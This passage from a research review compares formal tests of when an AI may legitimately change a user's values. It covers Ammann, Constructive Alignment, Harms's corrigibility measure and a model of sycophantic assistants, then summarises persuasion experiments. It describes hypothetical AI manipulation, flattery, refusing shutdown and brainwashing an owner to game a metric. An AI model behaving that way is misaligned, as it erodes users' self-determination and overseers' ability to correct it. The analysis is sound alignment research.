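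An AI could obstruct such changes without forbidding anything. Ammann bases her explanation on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. When a school measures learning by grades, its pupils and teachers pay more attention to what grades measure and less to curiosity or wisdom, so they have fewer chances to notice that the grades leave something out. In another of her examples, an AI screens job applications by a firm's existing criteria. A human recruiter might realise halfway through that the firm needs a different kind of person, but the AI applies the criteria more consistently, so the firm never discovers this need. An assistant that suggests hobbies based on a user's existing tastes has a similar effect, and would not have suggested a second jazz concert to Daniel.

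This gives her test an advantage over objectives that only penalise influence, since it also counts excessive caution as a failure. But she offers no way to measure legitimacy. She does use performative power, a measure computer scientists developed of how far a firm can steer its platform's users, but a firm with a lot of it could in principle steer them by legitimate means. Ammann regards the value changes that performative power drives as illegitimate because the users take no meaningful part in them.

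She also expects commercial systems to make people's values simpler and easier to predict, for example by narrowing someone's tastes until they always order burger and fries. Her test doesn't depend on this simplification, because Elsa would have a complaint against the cult even if it had made her tastes richer.

### Equal chances of changing one's mind

*On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, which leaves the choice of values to the user, contains a test for conversations about values. Both participants should have a roughly equal probability of changing their minds, so that one side does not do all the persuading. The author suggests modelling the participants as two agents whose objectives evolve as they interact. For a user and an AI, the condition amounts to

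$$P(\text{user's values change})\approx P(\text{AI's values change})$$

The cult fails this test, since its established members will not lose their love of jazz by talking to Elsa. Daniel's weeks of listening were not a conversation, so the test does not apply to them. But suppose his friend, who is devoted to jazz, had talked him into liking it only by explaining what she loved about it. His complaints would hardly have put her off, so by this test her influence on him would have been unacceptable.

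Many teachers would fail for the same reason. Under the proposal, an AI may supply accurate data and valid inferences without symmetry, so a chemistry teacher would pass. But a music teacher who wants her pupils to appreciate jazz could fail. Suppose 30 per cent of her pupils come to love it, and each pupil has a one in a thousand chance of talking her out of it. She is then 300 times as likely to change a pupil's mind as the pupil is to change hers. The difference may reflect her twenty years of listening, which are a good reason to take her seriously.

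A developer could repair the test by asking how each side would respond to an equally good argument. The teacher would then pass if a strong new objection to jazz would make her reconsider, even though her pupils rarely produce one. This version seems closer to what the author wants. But the developer would have to say what makes an argument about values a good one, and different answers would favour different values.

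Passing the test does not guarantee much either. An AI could manipulate a user while being just as easy for the user to manipulate. It could also give up a minor preference about punctuation while the user gives up a religion, because the test compares how likely the changes are, not how large. And if the AI starts every conversation afresh, it loses any change in its values when the conversation ends, while the user's may last for years. One system could therefore move a million people in the same direction without any lasting change to its own values.

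### Five limits on how an AI may change someone

Kanwal and Tran think some influence on people's preferences is inevitable, and that ParetoUD, which gives each of a person's possible selves a veto, is too cautious. Their alternative, Constructive Alignment, has the AI maximise its estimate of a person's wellbeing over a whole interaction, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints. They call these constraints "meta-preferences", which here means rules about how a system may change a person, whether or not that person has thought about them.

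*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers of what someone wants. A person may take on more work to support their family, for example, and find that the work keeps them away from it. Let D_t measure how strongly the layers disagree at time t, given the person's preferences θ_t and their situation. Added up from the start to the final time T, the disagreement must not exceed a limit:

$$D_0+\gamma D_1+\gamma^2 D_2+\dots+\gamma^T D_T\le\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

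The factor γ, which is at most 1, lets the developer count distant conflicts for less.

In Ammann's cases, suppose that one AI plays Daniel's friend and another plays the cult. Daniel wants to go home but also wants to understand jazz, so his disagreement starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 a week. With γ set to 1, the total is 1.5. Elsa's disagreement is 0.6 in the first week and zero afterwards, because by then every layer of her preferences favours jazz. With a limit of 1, Daniel's AI breaks the rule and Elsa's does not. These numbers are invented, but the problem is general, because learning to value something new often involves a period of conflict, and thorough indoctrination can end the conflict quickly.

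*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person approve of what happened when they look back on it. D_refl measures how dissatisfied they are with the whole course of events, judged by θ_T, their preferences at the final time T:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau)=D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)<\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Daniel is glad that he persevered. Elsa is also glad that she joined the cult, because the cult has changed the preferences she judges it by. If someone is manipulated into fully approving of the manipulation, D_refl is zero, however strongly they would have objected beforehand. The constraint therefore catches only manipulation that partly fails. Final reward has the same weakness, because it also scores everything by the person's last values. Kanwal and Tran mention that a developer could instead require approval over a period of time. That would help if the cult's hold on Elsa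 wore off during the period.

*Bounded influence* is therefore the constraint that has to stop successful manipulation. It compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. The distance between them at time t is

$$\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

and the AI must keep both the total and each separate value within limits:

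$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le B,\qquad \Delta_\theta(t;\pi,\pi_0)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for all }t$$

Suppose love of jazz is measured from 0 to 1, and Daniel and Elsa would both have stayed at 0 under the baseline. Daniel gains 0.1 a week for eight weeks and then stays at 0.8, while Elsa reaches 0.8 in her first week. Over a year, Daniel's weekly distances from the baseline add up to 38.8 and Elsa's to 41.6. Only a budget between those totals would allow his change but not hers. A cult that changed someone's values at Daniel's pace would produce the same total as his.

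Another problem is that a lasting change adds to the sum every week, so it eventually exceeds any fixed budget. An AI that had helped Daniel to appreciate jazz might then have to make him stop appreciating it to stay within the budget.

Kanwal and Tran intend the second inequality to limit how fast a person changes, but as written it limits the person's distance from the baseline at each moment. It therefore gives the same result for Daniel and Elsa at 0.8, however quickly each got there. A developer could instead limit the weekly increase in distance. A maximum of 0.2 a week would allow Daniel's change and prevent Elsa's, but it would still allow a cult to change someone slowly.

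The formula compares expected preferences, so it can also miss large changes that cancel out. If an AI is equally likely to turn a moderate voter into a fervent supporter of the left or of the right, the voter's expected preference stays in the middle and the measured influence is zero.

*Epistemic integrity* says that the AI should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, if those beliefs affect what they want. For each such belief b, with an error of 𝓔(b), the constraint is

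$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\right]\le\mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

Kanwal and Tran found in earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape how students want to learn, and that correcting those theories changes the students' preferences. The constraint covers only factual errors, not moral disagreement. It would rule out a change in Elsa's values if a cult caused it by telling her that jazz cures illness, but not if the cult used drugs and exhaustion and told her nothing false.

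*Empowerment under uncertainty* is the only one of the five without an inequality. It requires the AI to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want or their preferences are unstable. This resembles Ammann's requirement that people remain able to change course, and it could protect Elsa in her first days with the cult. But the protection weakens as the AI becomes more confident about her preferences, and indoctrination would make them very easy to predict.

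The bound on influence therefore has to stop most of what the other constraints let through, but it measures only how far someone's preferences have moved. Kanwal and Tran make it more flexible by letting the baseline depend on the setting. In education, for instance, a developer might compare the AI with a human tutor. If a good music teacher would also have brought Daniel to love jazz, his distance from the baseline is close to zero and his AI passes. But if the same teacher would have succeeded with Elsa, the cult passes too, because it produced the same preferences, even though it used worse means.

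Kanwal and Tran describe the five constraints as one possible set, and leave the baseline, the tolerances and the measures of distance as open research questions. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention suits cases of manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where leaving someone alone may undermine their agency more than stepping in would.

### Rewarding an AI for leaving the user in control

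In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed instead building an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, meaning that it helps its user find and fix the AI's flaws and mistakes. The user has to be able to do this freely, so Harms needed a measure of whether the AI had left the user in control. He presented the measure as a rough attempt that was certainly wrong in places.

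The measure starts from power, which for Harms means that people's values affect the world through what they do. Let x be the person's environment, including the AI. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, from a fixed distribution Q that favours simple ones. Then

$$\text{power}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{v,v'\sim Q}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\substack{a\sim P(A\mid x,v)\\ d\sim P(D\mid x,v',a)}}[v(d)]-\mathbb{E}_{\substack{a'\sim P(A\mid x,v')\\ d'\sim P(D\mid x,v',a')}}[v(d')]\right]$$

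Both terms use v to score the outcome, d or d′. The person's action a follows from v in the first term, and the action a′ follows from v′ in the second. Everything else about the person, including body language, reflects v′ in both terms, so the difference between them shows how much the outcome depends on the action alone. Harms fixes Q in advance because an AI that used its real beliefs about people's values could raise the score by making those values more random.

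He illustrates the idea with a queen who gives pizza 80 points, cake 10 and broccoli minus 50. She orders her favourite nine times in ten. If her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 on average, about 31 more than if her order had followed from random values. With servants who never make a mistake, the difference rises to nearly 57. If they ignore her orders, read her face and always bring her favourite, the difference falls to zero, so by this measure she has no power over her dinner even though she gets exactly what she wants. Her power is also zero if the AI forces her to say "pizza" whatever she wants.

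Power alone does not protect the user's values. Because Q is fixed, the measure takes no account of which values the person actually holds, and an AI that maximised it would reshape them whenever this increased the person's power. Harms therefore multiplies by a second factor:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi)=\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times\text{sim}\left(P(V\mid\pi),P(V\mid\pi_0)\right)$$

Empowerment is the expected gain in power compared with a policy π₀ of doing nothing. The function sim measures how similar the user's likely values are under the two policies. It equals 1 if those values are the same and approaches 0 as they diverge.

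A policy that adds 40 points of power and leaves the user's values alone scores 40. One that adds 50 points but reduces the similarity to 0.6 scores only 30, so the AI chooses the first. A policy that adds 80 points with the same effect on the user's values scores 48. The penalty discourages changing the user's values, but a large enough gain in power can outweigh it.

The similarity factor also treats Daniel and Elsa alike, because both acquire the same new taste. The formula separates them only if the cult controls what Elsa does, which would reduce her power. If the cult changed her taste and then let her run her own life, it would score no lower than Daniel's friend. Harms acknowledges that the factor discourages changes people would welcome, and that even talking to someone about the history of philosophy could lower the score.

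He worked through a small problem on paper in which the AI acts, the user acts and the AI responds. He reasoned that even if the AI knows the user almost certainly wants it to shut down, it waits for the instruction, because after shutting down it could not respond if the user asked for something else. It helps the user express what they want and shuts down when told to.

The results were worse when Harms allowed several rounds and averaged the score over them. The AI might refuse to shut down early so that it could serve the user later. And if the user told it to make paperclips and then changed their mind, the first instruction would still count as much as the second. Harms also found a problem with the baseline, in which the AI did nothing. Its owner would presumably replace it, and the replacement might brainwash the owner. The original AI would then have a reason to brainwash the owner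 in the same way, to keep their values close to the baseline.

Harms suggested giving most weight to the present moment and comparing the user's values with what they would be if the AI froze for about a minute. This would let the AI protect the user from other manipulators, whereas the original formula penalises such protection even when the user asks for it. But a minute is too short for most changes in values to show up, so a gradual change could go undetected in every comparison.

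### The flaws Harms later found

About a year later, Harms reported that his formula for power rewards an AI for making the world terrible. He had expected the AI to maximise the first term by obeying the user. But it can also raise the score by lowering the second term, which is subtracted from the first.

Suppose the queen gives her favourite food 100 points, the other food 0 and going hungry minus 100. Under Q, her favourite is equally likely to be pizza or cake, and her order always reveals the values it came from. With obedient servants, the first term is 100. In the second term she gets the favourite of v′, which is also the favourite of v half the time, so that term is 50 and her power is 100 − 50 = 50.

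Now suppose the servants can also read her face. They obey if her order conflicts with her real tastes, and let her go hungry if the two agree. In the first term, the order matches her tastes half the time, so the term is the average of 100 and −100, which is 0. In the second term, the order always matches, so she always goes hungry and the term is −100. Her power is 0 − (−100) = 100, twice what it was with obedient servants. Real people usually act on their own values, so she would nearly always go hungry.

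This undermines the favourable result for the shutdown problem, because the formula does not give its highest reward to the obedient behaviour Harms described. He considered removing the second term, but an AI that received an ambiguous instruction might then do whatever the majority of simple sets of values would favour, which could include accumulating power. Another possible fix was to keep the minus sign and add a third set of random values. He decided to keep the formula only as a warning, and noted that few people had checked the mathematics.

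He also became less confident that developers could start with a nearly corrigible AI and improve it step by step. Fixing a small flaw in behaviour may require a large change to the system, and the visible signs of a problem can disappear before the problem does. He still thinks corrigibility is a more promising target than full alignment with human values, since developers who narrowly miss it might be able to recover.

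A commenter on the original proposal raised a more basic objection. Corrigibility was attractive because nobody would have to work out what human values are. But Harms's version depends on the AI not manipulating the user's values, and the commenter thought researchers were still far from understanding or formalising manipulation. Harms replied that the AI would need a rough grasp of human values, but its designers would not have to specify them in advance. He suggested training it on uncontroversial examples of manipulation in a narrow range of tasks and making it passive everywhere else. The commenter worried that the examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that luck would determine which one the AI learned. Harms's reply makes the proposal more practical, but the people who choose the examples would still have to decide what counts as manipulation.

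Another commenter suggested treating each instruction as permission for an ordinary amount of influence. A user who asks to learn about philosophy expects to change their mind about something, but not to be steered towards a particular school. Harms liked the idea but saw a loophole. If a propagandist paid AI systems to change their users' values, an AI could use the permitted influence to do that. The commenter agreed that both the kind and the amount of influence should be typical of the task. This rule would allow the influence of Daniel's friend if he had asked her to explain jazz, but it would not allow the cult's drugs.

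### What each test takes as given

| Test | Daniel | Elsa | What the developer must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Acceptable | Unacceptable | An account of when someone is directing their own life |
| Symmetric persuasion | Does not apply, unless his friend persuaded him | Unacceptable | A way to separate facts from values |
| Constructive Alignment | Depends on the baseline and limits | Depends on the baseline and limits | A baseline, five tolerances or rules, and a measure of factual error |
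| Harms's measure | Penalised for the change in values | Penalised for it, and for any loss of control over her actions | A baseline and a way to infer the user's values |

Ammann's test gives the expected answer in both cases, but it relies on self-determination, which is nearly as hard to define as legitimacy. An engineer could not calculate self-determination from a record of what Daniel and Elsa did. The formulas of Kanwal and Tran and of Harms are closer to being calculable because they measure where a person's values end up, but they therefore omit the process that distinguishes the two cases.

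A developer could try to combine the approaches by choosing a legitimate process as the baseline, such as a teacher whom the pupil can leave at any time. This would build Ammann's judgement of legitimacy into the formula, although someone would still have to make that judgement. The formula would still not distinguish the teacher from a cult that produces the same result. For that, the developer would have to compare the AI's methods with the teacher's, for example whether the person can leave and what happens if they try.

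## Whether an AI can help without changing the user's values

Every test of acceptable influence requires someone to judge how an AI may change a person. A developer might hope to avoid that judgement by building an AI that helps people and leaves their values alone. But a developer who promises this could mean any of three things:

- *No effect*: the user's values develop just as they would have without the AI.
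- *No incentive*: the AI may affect the user's values, but it gains nothing by doing so.
- *No unacceptable effect*: the AI may affect the user's values, but only in legitimate ways.

An AI can affect its users without having an incentive to do so. For example, a recommender that gains nothing from its users' anger may still make them angry. An incentive also doesn't guarantee an effect, since a clumsy propagandist has an incentive to change people's minds but may change nobody's. Few people would object to some deliberate influence on values, such as a music teacher trying to get her pupils to love jazz.

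Path-specific objectives aim to remove an AI's incentive to change the user's values, and Ammann's account of legitimacy concerns which effects on those values are acceptable. Either approach is needed only if the AI affects them.

### True information and good plans

*On The Formal Definition of Alignment* proposes that an AI give people only true information and good plans. This is the most obvious way to avoid changing their values, since an AI that never argues about values might seem unable to change them.

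However, no adviser can mention everything. Suppose Omar inherits a small farm from an uncle he barely knew, and asks his assistant what he should know before deciding what to do with it. The assistant has hundreds of true and relevant facts, but Omar will read about five. Facts about the rare birds that nest in the hay meadow may lead him to get up early to watch them, while facts about the families who have worked the land for generations may lead him to visit them. If the assistant says nothing, he will get his information from the land agent's brochure.

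In a possible case with invented numbers, Omar gives wildlife a weight of 0.2, the village 0.2 and his income 0.6. Each fact about wildlife or the village, together with the experiences it leads to, moves 0.06 from income to that subject. The brochure moves 0.1 from wildlife and 0.1 from the village to income. Keeping the meadow scores 10 for wildlife, 2 for the village and 1 for income. Renting the farm cheaply to a neighbour scores 3, 10 and 4, and selling it to a developer scores 0, 0 and 10.

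| What Omar reads | Weights on wildlife, village and income | Keep the meadow | Rent to a neighbour | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five facts about wildlife | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Five facts about the village | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Only the brochure | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.0 |

In each case, Omar ends up with different values and makes a different decision, which he then thinks is right. The assistant has told him nothing false and recommended no values.

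The assistant could try to be balanced by giving Omar two facts about wildlife and two about the village. His weights would then be 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36, and he would rent the farm to a neighbour. But someone has to decide which topics to balance, and the assistant could just as well have balanced birds against taxes. Choosing facts at random would prevent the assistant from steering Omar towards a particular result, but the facts he heard would still affect him.

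Omar may have changed only his beliefs, since he didn't know about the birds before. To test this, the assistant could later give him all the facts he missed. If he would then arrive at the same weights regardless of which facts he read first, the difference was only one of information. But if a spring of watching birds has made him care more about wildlife in places he will never own or visit, his values have changed. This can happen even when all the facts he read are true, and how often it does is an empirical question.

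Even a plan that perfectly serves a user's current values can also change his later ones, because it affects what he experiences. With his original weights, Omar's best plan is to sell, which scores 6.0 against 5.0 for renting and 3.0 for keeping the meadow. If he follows that plan, he will never watch the birds or meet the neighbours. Delaying the sale until autumn might be only slightly worse for him and leave him with quite different values.

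This argument applies mainly to advice about unfamiliar and important decisions, which are the ones people most need help with. Someone who asks for the time of a train will almost certainly have the same values afterwards.

### Asking the user instead

Psychologists have found that asking people for a preference often helps to create it. So even if the assistant said less and only asked Omar what he wants, the question could help shape what he wants.

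In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets had almost the same average payoff. From each pair, the students chose the bet they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

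Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference every time they chose the safer bet: they asked a higher price for the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, while people choosing between bets have no such starting point. Students who reversed a preference had rated it as strongly as those who kept theirs, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

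In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews this and later research and concludes that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. He applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, including those about jobs, homes and surgery. In one experiment, 41 per cent of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but then put a higher price on the computer. In another, people chose between two road safety programmes, and 67 per cent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

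The wording of a question can also affect the answer. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) reports that 72 per cent of participants preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people from a disease to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. It also reports that describing the same problem differently can reverse such preferences. Omar might therefore favour wildlife if the assistant asks him to choose between the meadow and the developer's money, but favour the money if it asks what price he would accept for the meadow.

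Slovic describes a similar problem that the philosopher Douglas MacLean raised for doctors. Under a common model of informed consent, the doctor provides information and the patient decides. MacLean argued that this division of labour breaks down if the doctor's explanations and questions help construct the patient's preferences. He thought doctors should accept this role and try to perform it without dominating the patient, but he gave no simple rules for doing so.

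This research concerns preferences between particular options, so it is weaker evidence about lasting values. The changes may also be brief. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that shifted during a decision returned to their earlier level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. According to Slovic, two groups of economists eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repeated decisions, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe the disparity between people's valuations and choices as systematic.

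Most people will inherit a farm only once, so they cannot learn from repeated decisions as traders in an experiment can. Even a preference that lasts 15 minutes may lead Omar to sign a contract whose results he lives with for years.

### Small, predictable or chosen effects

The best defence of a neutral assistant is that these effects need not matter much. Many may be small or temporary. Some are predictable, so the assistant can correct for them, for example by asking Omar the question both ways and pointing out where his answers differ. The assistant could also let him choose his own sources, so that he selects the facts.

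All three points have some merit. Asking both questions is probably the most useful, because it shows Omar that he has not yet made up his mind. But if the assistant can predict which facts will make him a conservationist, it knowingly helps to choose his values whenever it chooses which facts to tell him, even if it gains nothing.

Letting Omar choose his sources gives him a larger part in the process, which makes any change in his values more legitimate. But the assistant or its designers made the list he chooses from, and he will probably choose what already interests him. If he cares mostly about income, he may never open the page about birds.

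Kanwal and Tran separate the AI's actions from the way it presents information, frames options and asks questions. Designers and institutions decide on this presentation, which can affect what users believe and what they want.

The reply therefore better supports a promise that the AI will have no unacceptable effect on the user's values than a promise that it will have no effect at all. It also assumes that small effects don't add up, but an assistant that people consult every day could push their values slightly in the same direction each time.

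### An assistant that closely follows its user

The model that Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published in July 2026 shows how such pushes could add up unnoticed. While the assistant pulls the user's values V towards its estimate M, it also keeps updating M to match V. The user meanwhile adapts towards E, the values that work best in present circumstances. For a single user, without random changes or social influence, the model consists of two equations:

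$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V)$$

$$\dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

The dots mean the change per step. Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how fast the user adapts to circumstances, and λ is how fast the assistant learns.

Suppose E moves steadily by v per step, as when an economy slowly changes and rewards different attitudes. After a while V and M move at the same speed as E, each a fixed distance behind it. The assistant's estimate moves at the speed λ(V − M), which must equal v, so the gap between the user and the estimate is

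$$V-M=\frac{v}{\lambda}$$

The assistant therefore pulls the user back with a force of αv/λ. To keep moving at speed v, the user has to adapt strongly enough to overcome this pull, so w(E − V) must equal v + αv/λ. The user's lag behind circumstances is then

$$E-V=\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

and the estimate lags behind circumstances by the sum of the two distances:

$$E-M=\frac{\alpha+\lambda+w}{\lambda w}\,v$$

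The table uses the default settings of Tomašev and colleagues, which are a learning rate of 0.1, an adaptation rate of 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step.

| Strength of influence (α) | User's lag behind circumstances | Estimate's lag behind circumstances | Gap between user and estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Without any influence from the assistant, the user's values lag 20 steps behind circumstances. They lag 40 steps behind with an influence of 0.1, and 120 steps behind with an influence of 0.5. In all three cases, the assistant's estimate is ten steps behind the user's values. A developer who measured only how well the assistant fits the user's current values would get the same result each time, because the assistant slows changes in the values it is measured against.

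Users would not notice either. In the model, the probability that people use the assistant depends on the gap d between their values and its estimate:

$$P=\exp(-\gamma d^2)$$

With the default γ of 5 and a gap of 0.02, people use the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time, whether they are 40 or 120 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They also prove that, under these assumptions, any increase in α makes the outcome worse, so no fixed level of influence avoids this harm.

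To detect the lag, a developer would have to compare the assistant's users with similar people who did not use it. This is the comparison with inaction again, and it's difficult if almost everyone uses an assistant.

The model can be extended to cover how an assistant selects information. In the basic version, users see their circumstances directly. If the assistant filters what they learn about the world, they adapt partly to E and partly to M. Suppose the assistant gives E and M equal weight and has no other influence (α = 0). It never argues with the user, and only makes the world look closer to what the user already values. The user's lag still rises from 0.04 to 0.10, while the gap between the user and the estimate stays at 0.02.

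### Sudden changes, faster learning and flattery

Circumstances can also change suddenly, such as when a new technology makes old habits useless. Tomašev and colleagues simulated such shocks in a population of users with assistants. The simulation also included random changes in values and social influence. They moved E by 0.8 and counted the steps until users were doing 90 per cent as well as before. Recovery took much longer when the assistants' influence was strong.

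A smaller simulation applied a larger shock of 1.5 at step 30 of 150. Users whose assistants had an influence of 0.1 were badly adapted at first but recovered quickly. Those whose assistants had an influence of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants, which still matched their outdated values.

The two equations show how large this effect can be for one user. If E jumps once and then stays still, a user moves halfway to it in about 14 steps without an assistant's influence, about 25 steps with an influence of 0.1, and about 80 with 0.5. The user still reaches E eventually. Tomašev and colleagues prove that the system always settles, and once E stops moving, M catches up with V and the pull disappears. What they call value lock-in is therefore a long delay in this case, although new shocks could keep arriving before users have recovered from the last one.

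Faster learning reduces the problem, because an assistant with an up-to-date estimate of the user's values pulls the user back less. The lag depends on the ratio of the assistant's influence to its learning rate. With an influence of 0.5, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.24 to 0.08, the same as when both are 0.1. In the shock simulations, recovery times rose sharply when influence was above 0.25 and the learning rate was below 0.1. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that if an assistant updates too quickly, its behaviour might swing back and forth.

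They also tested an assistant that reduces its influence when the user is far from E and restores it later. If its learning rate stayed low, its estimate stayed near the user's old values and pulled the user back toward them once its influence returned. Raising the learning rate while its influence was reduced largely prevented this. A real assistant could not follow the rule directly, because nobody can tell it what E is. It would need some indirect sign that the user's values no longer suited their circumstances.

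Flattery makes a poor fit harder to notice. Tomašev and colleagues add a sycophancy index s, between 0 and 1, which reduces the mismatch that users perceive:

$$P=\exp\left(-\gamma(1-s)d^2\right)$$

Suppose the gap is 0.5. Without sycophancy, people use the assistant 29 per cent of the time. If s is 0.8, they use it 78 per cent of the time, although it fits their values no better. Sycophancy therefore leads them to hand more tasks to an assistant that acts on the wrong values. It doesn't increase the assistant's influence on their values, because α in these equations does not depend on how often people use the assistant. If more use also increased that influence, as seems likely, sycophancy would increase it too.

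### What the result assumes

The model contains no data about real people, and a step does not correspond to any particular length of time. Its results depend mainly on two assumptions.

In the theorem's model, the assistant pulls its user towards the past, since M is a running average of the user's earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues call the strength of this pull, α, "alignment strength" because, they argue, people trust a well-aligned assistant more and so are more open to its influence. But an assistant could in principle follow its user's values closely without pulling on them, in which case α would be 0. The theorem therefore shows a downside of influencing people towards an outdated picture of themselves, not of alignment as such.

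An assistant might also pull its user towards values chosen by its developer. Another extension represents this by drawing the estimate partly towards a fixed set of such values, C. Suppose this pull is as strong as the assistant's learning rate and the assistant's influence on the user is 0.1. If circumstances don't change, the user settles halfway between E and C. If E and C are 1 apart, the gap between the user and the estimate is 0.25, so a measure of fit would show that something was wrong. The hidden lag therefore occurs only with an assistant guided solely by its user's past.

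The other assumption is that each environment has a best set of values and that moving towards it is good for people. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for example if a society is abandoning its protections for human rights. An assistant that kept its users 120 steps behind would then be protecting them. The equations are the same in both cases, so they can show that an assistant delays a change but not whether the delay is harmful.

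The best values may also depend partly on what people already value, since institutions respond to public opinion. When Tomašev and colleagues add this to the model, assistants slow the change in E as well. If institutions respond at the same rate as users adapt, E moves at half its outside speed when the assistants have no influence, a third when their influence is 0.1, and a seventh when it is 0.5. Users would then lag less behind their circumstances, because those circumstances would be changing more slowly. Measuring only how well users fit their circumstances would therefore miss much of the assistants' effect.

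## What experiments and usage data show about AI changing users

Thousands of people have taken part in experiments on whether talking to an AI changes what they think, but few of these experiments measured values. Suppose a council wants to build a bypass through a wood, and Priya opposes the plan. A chatbot might change her belief about how much traffic the bypass would take off her street, her attitude to the plan, or whether she signs a petition. It might also change how much she cares about woods compared with a quiet street. Only this last change is in her values. A new fact could produce the other three, and she might reverse them if the fact turned out to be wrong.

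### Beliefs and policy attitudes

Tomašev and colleagues cite two early experiments as evidence that AI can influence its users. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues had people write with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a policy issue, and the writers' own attitudes shifted. In 2024, Costello and colleagues had people talk with an AI about conspiracy theories they believed. Their belief fell by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Such a change in belief can happen without a change in values, since someone can stop believing in a government plot and still care just as much about honest government.

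In research by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 debated political issues with people. According to Tomašev and colleagues, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about its opponent. This figure doesn't measure how far anyone's attitude moved. Tailored arguments tend to appeal to values a person already has. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots that framed their arguments around political values shifted the attitudes of 336 participants. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while those with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched.

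*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four much larger experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated the stance again. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by giving information. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so the researchers could subtract any change from chatting or from answering the same questions twice.

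| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The groups of persuaders that made more claims changed attitudes more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

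This suggests that many participants changed their attitudes because their beliefs about the policies changed. Hackenburg and colleagues mention other possible explanations, such as people taking the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. None of these explanations involves a change in values, but the researchers did not measure values, so they cannot rule out such a change.

Most of the effect had faded when 2,782 participants rated the same stances again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers had registered a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up. Even so, it suggests that one conversation can have a small effect on a policy attitude for months.

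### Choices

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

The outcome was a choice about a small amount of real money. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Someone who gives more after hearing this may care about children as much as before but think their money will do more good.

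People's choices can change even when an experiment keeps the goal fixed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may produce the wrong reward function if it relies on a wrong assumption about how people choose. The usual remedy is to find a better assumption, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the assumption instead. They influenced those choices through training and the design of a questionnaire, without any persuasion by an AI.

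Participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a driving game. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin, and gains 50 points for reaching its goal. Suppose it starts six moves from the goal. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects three coins, for a score of 0. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a score of minus 3. The first clip has the higher score, but the second shows better decisions, because if there are no more coins, the second vehicle can finish with 44 points and the first with only 41. One common assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher score, and another is that they prefer the clip with the better decisions.

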